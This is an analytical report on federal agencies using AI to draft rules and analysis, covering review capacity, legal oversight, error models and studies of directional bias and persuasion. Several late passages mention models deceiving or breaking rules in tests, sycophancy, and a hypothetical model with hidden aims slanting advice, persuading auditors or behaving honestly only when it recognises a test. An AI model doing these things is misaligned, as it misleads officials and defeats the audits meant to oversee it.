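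Models can check other models' work, with mixed results. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93, so using several models is worthwhile. The seven errors that they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did count them for another AI checker, which found 60% of planted errors and was right in 83% of its warnings. In a draft with ten errors, that checker would give about seven warnings, six of them justified, and miss four errors. The human reviewer would have to find those four, and may be less alert after seeing that software has already checked the text.

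One trial has tested whether such warnings improve people's own decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT, with planted errors in half the cases. Some doctors also saw a note on how accurate ChatGPT generally is, and a traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the note.

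A plain warning takes less effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had learned that the AI could be wrong later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who had not. People needed to notice only one error to be counted, so they could have missed others.

Perhaps the most natural remedy is for people to form their own view before they see the AI's answer, so that they can't anchor on it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 American doctors in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Doctors without AI scored 75%, those who wrote down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but those who saw the AI's diagnosis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

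This doesn't refute the remedy of thinking first, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors. The AI alone scored 87%, so doctors who followed it usually did better. Thinking first should matter most when the AI is wrong, and the trial wasn't designed to measure that. The trial also found that when doctors entered their own diagnoses before asking for the AI's, the AI's list included all of theirs in 48% of the cases examined, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI had probably adjusted its list to match theirs. An analyst who wants an independent check should therefore write down a view first and keep it out of the prompt.

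## Can thinned agencies still check what AI drafts for them?

Agencies with fewer staff can probably still check what AI drafts for them if they use it to save time on drafting and not to produce many more drafts. An office that loses reviewers and doubles its output will check a much smaller share of what it sends out, and no government-wide rule prevents this for most analytic work. No public figures seem to exist on how many errors get past federal reviewers, so the best evidence comes from federal rules, agencies' plans and an audit of the Internal Revenue Service.

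### What the White House requires

The government-wide rules are in memorandum M-25-21 of 3 April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. In it, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), tells agencies to remove needless obstacles to AI and reserves the strictest safeguards for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, people's rights, their access to public programmes, or health and safety.

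For these uses, an agency must test the tool beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, ensure human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this, and must stop using any high-impact tool that doesn't comply.

The memorandum requires only that the oversight be "suitable for high-impact use cases". It doesn't specify how many people should review the output, how long they should take or what they need to know about the subject. An office that has lost its specialists could therefore still claim to comply.

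Vought lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the safety of hazardous chemicals, decisions about benefits, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision. Drafting regulations and analysing policy are not on the list. They could meet the general definition of high-impact, since an AI-written estimate of avoided deaths might be a principal basis for a pollution limit. But the agency decides whether the estimate was a principal basis, and can say that the official relied on other evidence. An agency that exempts a listed use has to explain why in writing and publish a summary, but it doesn't have to record anything for an unlisted use.

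Small pilots are also exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would seriously impede critical operations. The intelligence agencies don't have to follow the high-impact rules at all.

A light approach makes sense for much office work, since tasks like tidying up an email with a chatbot don't need an impact assessment. Vought also told each agency to write its own policy on generative AI, with "adequate safeguards and oversight mechanisms", and existing standards for the information agencies publish still apply. So for most AI-written analysis, the amount of review depends on the agency.

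### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to use Google Gemini, a language model, to draft regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. One of the more than 100 employees at a demonstration in December recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations.

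Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues in January that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," he said, according to meeting notes. "We want good enough." He added that the department was "flooding the zone."

The department's case is mainly about speed. Writing a complicated rule can take years, and an outdated or inadequate rule may stay in force in the meantime. Daniel Cohen, an agency attorney, told colleagues the tools would help them "do our job better and faster". The presenter called most of the explanatory text in the department's rules "word salad" and expected staff to deal with any fabricated content. Some of that text is routine, and "good enough" may be a sensible standard for a rule that abolishes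 an obsolete form. Neither the department nor Zerzan answered ProPublica's questions.

In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part people have to obey. Another employee understood that staff would "proofread this machine product", which is much less than substantive review. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to letting a high school intern write the rules.

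The plan may also be less advanced than Zerzan suggested. He called the department the "point of the spear" for the whole government, but one administration technology official told ProPublica that this was "very much a marketing thing".

A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which it had not yet published. Outsiders may not be able to identify that rule when it appears. Jordan Ascher is a lawyer at Governing for Impact, a policy group that has criticised the administration's plans for AI. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, he acknowledges that the law may not require agencies to disclose every use of AI. In a formal comment on a proposed OPM rule, his group asked whether the agency had used AI and, if so, which product, what prompts staff had entered and how they had checked the answers.

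More is known about how agencies handle public comments. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). Former officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules made with AI.

### How courts test a rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, people harmed by a rule can usually sue, and the court must set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges examine whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasonable explanation, not whether they would have made the same choice.

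In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), the Transportation Department had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the department, partly because it had not considered simply requiring airbags.

The Court said an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence or gives an implausible explanation. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis point out that language models are prone to similar errors. A model may invent a fact, lose track of evidence in a long document or agree too readily with the person who wrote the prompt.

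Ascher and Lewis also argue that an agency can't just approve what a model writes. Agencies that base a rule on a mathematical model must already explain and defend its assumptions, and Ascher and Lewis think agencies should likewise explain how they chose, prompted and checked a language model. As an extreme case, they cite DOGE's 2025 plan to repeal half of all federal regulations with AI's help. It allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated repeal proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment.

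These arguments may not succeed. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) describes them as reasonable but "untested". Agencies may also review drafts more carefully than DOGE proposed. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using AI, and the EPA says people must still supervise the AI it uses to sort comments.

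Lauren McFerran, who heads a technology institute at the AFL-CIO union federation, warns in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that courts can't see how an AI system reached its conclusion. But courts seldom see how officials reached theirs either. Dan Berkovitz, a former financial regulator, says that regulatory commissioners decide after discussing the issues with staff, and that those conversations aren't usually part of the record a court reviews (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2025). If the written reasons are sound and staff can defend each step, it may not matter much to a judge who drafted them.

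Courts review rules late because people can generally sue only once a rule is final, and the rule may already be in force while the case continues. Court review of other government decisions also comes late. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge in fewer than 120 characters whether humanities grants involved diversity programmes. The public learned of this through a lawsuit over grants the government had already cancelled.

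Court review is also partial. Judges usually defer to an agency on scientific questions, so a court might accept either 58 or 113 avoided deaths from a tighter pollution limit if the rule explained the figure well. A judge is more likely to notice the weaker study if a commenter objected to it. Courts also review a rule only if someone is willing and able to sue. Most analysis never becomes part of a rule, and courts rarely see the memo that leads an official to leave a limit unchanged or the intelligence assessment that leads a president to act.

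### The tax agency's AI staff

GAO found that the IRS lost many of the people who understood its AI tools while it was planning to use more of them. The agency listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, though it had been using some of them before listing them. In August 2025 the Treasury's chief information officer told the department's technology offices to start using approved AI tools immediately.

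The 63 people who had worked on AI in the research and statistics unit made up about 10% of its staff. Most had designed, developed or overseen AI projects. The team that governs AI across the agency lost over three-quarters of its people, including contractors. A team under the chief technology officer lost two support contracts and half its staff. It paused its support for 10 of its 11 projects.

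Pausing a project that nobody can supervise makes sense, but the greater danger comes from tools that remain in use. The IRS didn't always know which ones it had. Its list of AI tools left out several that helped investigators build criminal cases. The agency took more than two years to list a system for detecting employees who might be security threats. Over a quarter of the entries had no explanation of how the tool was supposed to benefit the agency.

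The loss of tax auditors could make the AI worse too. The IRS trains some models on the results of past audits, and fewer auditors will produce fewer results. Officials told GAO that the agency might not have enough data to update its models when tax laws change. It would presumably also have less data for checking them.

The IRS had not worked out which AI skills it needed or how to replace those it had lost. A workforce planning official said the Treasury and the IRS had to finish their strategic plans first. The hiring freeze kept the agency from using its special authority to recruit data scientists quickly, so it was relying on training existing staff. GAO thinks training can fill some of the gaps but not all.

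The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to plan for the AI skills it needs. In February 2026 it brought back a process in which tax specialists, data scientists and lawyers review high-impact uses of AI. GAO did not measure whether more errors were getting through, and many of the tools answer taxpayers' questions or handle office tasks. The audit is therefore better evidence of the agency's capacity to check AI than of the quality of its analysis.

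### An official who thinks human review is "untenable"

Many agencies promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that this was "untenable" in government. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said, as Will reports. He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to staff.

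Rojas would let AI agents run without a person only if the agents had minimal privileges and a minimal role, the agency had a good risk management framework, and staff analysed its networks, isolated their sensitive parts and monitored the tools continuously. Such an arrangement could comply with M-25-21, which doesn't require a person to approve every output, even in high-impact uses.

Rojas's safeguards suit IT, where they can prevent an agent from deleting a database or sending files to the wrong place, and software can watch for both. But limiting an agent's access wouldn't stop it from relying on the weaker of two health studies, and network monitoring wouldn't reveal that it had. Rojas was talking about IT, so his remarks are not evidence that the Agriculture Department publishes policy analysis nobody has read.

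Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, told the same conference that he favoured human review. He compared AI to a gun given to a child, and said that whoever hands it over remains responsible for the consequences. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models so that staff can trust the output, and it monitors those models continuously.

### How many errors get through

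*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) proposes that agencies generate only as much AI text as their staff can review. It also advises against using AI when checking the answer would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can easily check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one named court case, but checking that it is consistent with every relevant case would be much harder.

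Summaries of public comments are hard to check, because staff may have to read all the comments to know whether a summary missed an important one. Ascher suggests trying the tools on past rules, for which the agency has already identified the significant comments. Agencies could use the same test to check the claim by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, that AI agents can find the unique comments that need a response.

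A simple model with invented numbers shows why the amount of text matters:

errors left per draft = E × (1 − s × c)

E is the number of errors in a draft, s is the share of the draft that reviewers check, and c is the share of errors they catch in that part. Suppose a draft has 10 evenly spread errors, and reviewers check 80% of it and catch three-quarters of the errors in that part. They find six and miss four.

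Now suppose that 40% of the reviewers leave and AI doubles the number of drafts. The remaining reviewers have 60% of the original review time for twice as much text, so they can check only 24% of each draft (80% × 0.6 / 2). They find 1.8 errors per draft on average and miss 8.2. The office now issues two drafts for every one it issued before, and those two contain 16.4 uncaught errors, up from 4 in the one.

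| Reviewers | Drafts | Share checked | Errors left per draft | Errors left in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| 40% fewer | 1 | 48% | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| All | 2 | 40% | 7 | 14 |
| 40% fewer | 2 | 24% | 8.2 | 16.4 |

Doubling the number of drafts adds more errors than losing the reviewers does, because it leaves less time for each draft and the second draft has 10 errors of its own. The Transportation Department lost a net of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, or about 7%. If it lost the same share of its reviewers, the rest would miss about 4.4 errors per draft at the old output. With twice as many drafts, they would miss about 7.2 in each, or 14.4 across the two. "Flooding the zone" could therefore do more harm than the department's staff losses. However, the department may have lost a larger share of its rule writers, since more than 100 of those who left were attorneys.

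### What would change the result

The model assumes that people who used to write drafts don't become reviewers. Suppose instead that an office has five writers and five reviewers. Four people leave, and AI takes over the drafting so that the remaining six can all review. If the office produces no more drafts than before, they can check 96% of each draft and leave 2.8 errors in it, fewer than before the cuts. This is the best argument for AI in an office that has shrunk. It depends on the AI needing little supervision while it writes, and on managers not using the time saved to demand more drafts. With twice as many drafts, the six would leave 6.4 errors in each.

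Reviewers' skill matters little when they have time to check only 24% of a draft. If they catch 30% of the errors in that part, which is toward the low end of results in the experiments with planted errors, they leave 9.3 of 10 errors in the whole draft. Perfect reviewers would still leave 7.6. When reviewers check 80% of a draft, those who catch 30% of the errors they could find leave 7.6, while perfect reviewers leave 2. Training reviewers therefore won't help much unless they also have time to check more of the draft.

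However, the model also assumes that reviewers choose what to check at random, and a specialist wouldn't. Suppose four of the 10 errors could change the decision, and a specialist knows to start with the passages that contain them. Even with time to check only 24% of the draft, the specialist could miss just one of the four, while someone who checked passages at random would miss 3.3 on average. An agency short of reviewers therefore has the most to gain from keeping those who know where serious mistakes are likely to be.

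Better drafts would help. In the office with 40% fewer reviewers and twice the output, each draft would need to start with about 4.9 errors instead of 10 for reviewers to miss only four. To bring the total across two drafts back to four, each would need to start with about 2.4. Newer language models may achieve that on some tasks, but if they mainly eliminate the obvious errors, reviewers will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

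AI-assisted checking could help as much. If a checker found 60% of the errors, like the one tested on research papers, and human reviewers checked 24% of the draft, about 3.3 errors would remain. Even if dealing with the checker's warnings left staff no time for other checking, only four errors per draft would remain, the same as before the cuts, though with twice as many drafts the total would be eight. The result would be worse if the checker did less well on regulations than on research papers, or if staff could not tell which warnings were right.

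A more modest tool could show reviewers the passage that supports each claim. If this halved checking time, they could check 48% of each draft and leave 6.4 errors instead of 8.2.

An office that followed Ascher's principle would measure how much it could review before deciding how much to draft. If it had lost 40% of its reviewers and had no faster way to check, it would have to produce 40% fewer drafts to keep checking 80% of each one.

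## What changes if a model's errors all lean one way?

This report has so far treated errors the same regardless of their direction. But a model can make directional errors, which recur in the same direction across many outputs. For example, it might slightly underestimate the cost of one kind of regulation in every memo. Averaging several outputs reduces scattered errors but does not remove an error they all share.

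### Ten estimates and a shared lean

Suppose ten analysts independently estimate the cost of a rule, and each is typically off by 10%. Some are too high and others too low, so the average of the ten is typically off by only about 3%. If all ten relied on a model that puts every cost 5% too low, their average would still be about 5% too low, however many more estimates they added:

typical error of the average = √(L² + s²/n)

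L is the shared lean, s is the typical scatter of one estimate, and n is the number of estimates.

| Estimates averaged | Typical error without a lean | Typical error with a 5% lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 5.1% |

If a model overstates every benefit by 5%, most decisions will stay the same, but all the mistakes will favour spending. Suppose an official is deciding on 100 projects whose true ratios of benefits to costs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, and approves any project that seems to be worth more than it costs. With this model, the official wrongly approves about five projects. If the model were equally likely to overstate or understate each benefit by 5%, the official would still get about five wrong, but roughly half of those would be wrongful rejections.

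### Why one memo hides it

A reader can't detect a consistent lean from one memo, because a cost estimate that is 5% too low looks like ordinary uncertainty, and the sources may be real and the arithmetic correct. A model that always used the study that found the weaker link between fine particles and deaths would estimate 58 avoided deaths instead of 113, and could give good reasons for that choice each time. Someone could detect the pattern only by comparing many of the model's estimates with estimates people made without it.

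Comparing a model's answer with an analyst's on a single question isn't enough to reveal a 5% lean. If each scatters by 10%, their answers will typically differ by about 14% from scatter alone. Over 32 questions, the random part of the average difference shrinks to about 2.5%, and the lean starts to stand out. If the analyst has the same lean as the model, the comparison won't reveal it even over 1,000 questions.

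*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI company xAI's model, with their Wikipedia counterparts. Many pairs were very similar, but where they diverged, Grokipedia was further to the right. The comparison shows that the two encyclopedias lean differently, but it doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

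Asking a second company's model is a weaker check than it seems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 forecasting questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. All three overestimated the chance of a yes answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three estimates that are each typically off by 10% reduces the typical error only to 9.2%. If the errors were independent, averaging would reduce it to 5.8%.

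The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates the problem. Every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when something unexpected happens, and the human range comes from other research. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent sources. The models Spiro tested are also older than those in use in late 2026.

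### Where a lean could come from

A model's errors may lean one way because of its training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state-controlled media make up as much as 17.8% of the web text available in Uyghur. This matters to an intelligence analyst who uses a model to read foreign sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated a pro-Russian network's false claims in about a third of their responses. The audit probably asked about subjects the network covers, so the share in everyday use should be much lower.

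Researchers have documented many such biases, but it is harder to prove that training data caused any one of them, because developers also shape a model's answers after the initial training. The closest example to government advice is *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which tested several models on diplomatic scenarios. Some recommended escalation much more than others, and the models often recommended less escalation when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain. *LLMs are metaphor machines* cites research by Peters and Chin-Yee showing that models also overgeneralise when summarising scientific papers, which could make the evidence in a briefing look stronger than it is.

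A second possible source is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The evidence for it in current models is strong. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model tested gave more considerations for the user's position than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) points out that a model can also agree by leaving out a caveat the user wouldn't like. These errors partly cancel across a whole population because users disagree with each other, but they may not inside an agency whose staff all know what its leaders want to hear.

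The effect on decisions is less certain. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also tested chatbots more sycophantic than any model on the market, and these chatbots did not push people's choices further apart.

The last possible source of a lean is a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers and outside researchers have seen models deceive people or break rules to complete a task, mostly in tests. But nobody seems to have shown that a model slanted its advice to a government for this reason. Such a lean would also be hard to tell from one caused by training data, since the memos could look the same.

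### Does the lean reach the reader?

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured whether slanted AI text changes what people conclude. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had Americans read about a 1919 strike and student protests in 1968, either in text from Wikipedia or in summaries by GPT-4o. The summaries were accurate, and the researchers had not asked for a slant, but people who read them gave slightly more liberal answers to related political questions than Wikipedia's readers did.

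In another experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write short essays with an autocomplete tool programmed to favour one side. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants' opinions moved towards that side, even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the tool's words. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced.

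The largest of these experiments tested deliberate persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy. Either a person or an AI model tried to change the participant's mind, and participants weren't told which. The AI shifted opinion by about 13 points out of 100, compared with about 8 for elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could win bonuses.

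The table converts the results to a common scale, although the questions differed too much for an exact comparison.

| What people did | Participants or conversations | Model | Slant requested? | Shift in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read two short histories | 1,912 people | GPT-4o | No | 2.5 |
| Read the same histories with a liberal framing | Same experiment | GPT-4o | Yes | 5 |
| Wrote an essay with autocomplete | 1,485 people | GPT-3.5 | Yes | About 12 |
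| Discussed a policy | About 16,000 conversations | Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | About 13 |

The unrequested lean had about half the effect of the liberal framing in the same experiment, and about a fifth of the effect of the autocomplete tool or the policy conversations. Its effect was too small to detect when Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Karell, the study's senior author, calls the effects "modest" but thinks they could compound with frequent use, according to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026).

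The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study seems to have outperformed coached debaters mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Participants largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later.

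*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) comes closer to an official's work, because participants divided a government budget. They shifted money towards a biased chatbot's position regardless of their own party. The study had only 299 participants, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*.

Warning people about a model's bias has had mixed results. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some writers that the autocomplete tool was biased, and their opinions shifted as much as those of writers who weren't told. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had read that its training data favoured the opposing party. But it was arguing for the consensus view among economists, so the warning made people less likely to accept what was probably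 good advice. An official who distrusts a model in general could also reject good advice.

### From survey participants to officials

Like the participants, officials who read briefings have little time, read fluent text on subjects they may not know well, and usually can't check each claim. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health topics. Attitudes moved towards the AI summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Unfamiliarity seems to matter, because summaries that stressed benefits had a larger effect on people who knew less about the topic.

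These experiments differ greatly from agency work, however. In most of them, researchers told the model to take a side, while an agency would normally ask for a balanced analysis. Participants had little at stake and mostly gave opinions on questions with no correct answer. Officials can ask for the underlying data, and their colleagues may object. On the other hand, an official may read AI-assisted briefings every day for years, and none of these experiments tested that.

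### The safety argument

The safety argument starts from the claim that officials increasingly rely on analysis from models. With fewer independent analysts, errors that all lean one way would go unnoticed for longer and affect more decisions. This would be true whether the lean came from training data or from a model's hidden aims.

Agencies clearly use models to draft and summarise, and some slanted text probably gets past reviewers because of automation bias. It is much less clear how often a model's conclusion, rather than its wording, reaches a senior official. There seem to be no public figures on this.

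The loss of independent analysts is the best-documented part of the argument. Agencies have lost staff, and the government has closed or shrunk several offices that gave second opinions. The number of independent views could fall even faster than the number of analysts if those who remain consult the same few models. Spiro looked for this effect among forecasters on the website Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. After adjusting for the forecasters' movement towards the right answers, he found no significant movement towards the models' answers. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also measured forecasts only a few months after the launch, so it is weak evidence about habits in 2026.

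Nobody seems to have measured how long a lean in government analysis goes unnoticed. In the earlier example, detecting a lean of 5% took 32 double estimates. An office that could make 16 a year would need two years, and one that could make four would need eight. Outcomes sometimes reveal a lean sooner, as when a jobs forecast is too high every month. Outside researchers can also test public models, which is how most of the leans described here were found. But they can't see classified questions, or the documents and instructions that an agency gives its own version of a model.

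In the most serious version of the argument, a model with unintended aims persuades the people auditing it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this concern but don't test it. Their results make it somewhat more plausible that a model could persuade an auditor, but they don't show that any model would try.

### Human leans and repeatable tests

Human advisers' errors lean too. In 2002, most intelligence agencies were wrong in the same direction about Iraq's nuclear programme. Spiro also found that before ChatGPT, forecasters overestimated and underestimated in much the same subject areas as the models later did. That comparison covers only five areas, but it suggests that models learned some of their leans from people. If so, replacing an analyst with a model might add no new lean.

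Analysts at different agencies have different training, sources and interests, so some of their biases cancel out or at least lead to an argument. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on Iraq partly because its analysts reached their own view. If every agency used the same model, that variety could disappear and there might be nobody to dissent.

The best reply is that an agency can test a model in ways it can't test a person. It can give the model the same scenario 1,000 times, changing only the name of the country, and see whether the advice changes. It can also measure sycophancy by stating opposite opinions in different prompts. An analyst would notice the repetition by the second or third version. Once an agency has measured a model's bias, it can correct for it or choose another model, whereas a senior adviser's bias may last a whole career.

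These tests find only the biases that someone thinks to look for. Swapping country names wouldn't reveal that a model prefers weaker studies of air pollution. The agency would need a toxicologist or an epidemiologist to detect that. Using a second model as the judge may not help, since *AI–AI bias* found that models tend to prefer text written by models. A model with unintended aims might also recognise a test and answer it honestly, so a good score would be weaker evidence against such aims than against ordinary bias.
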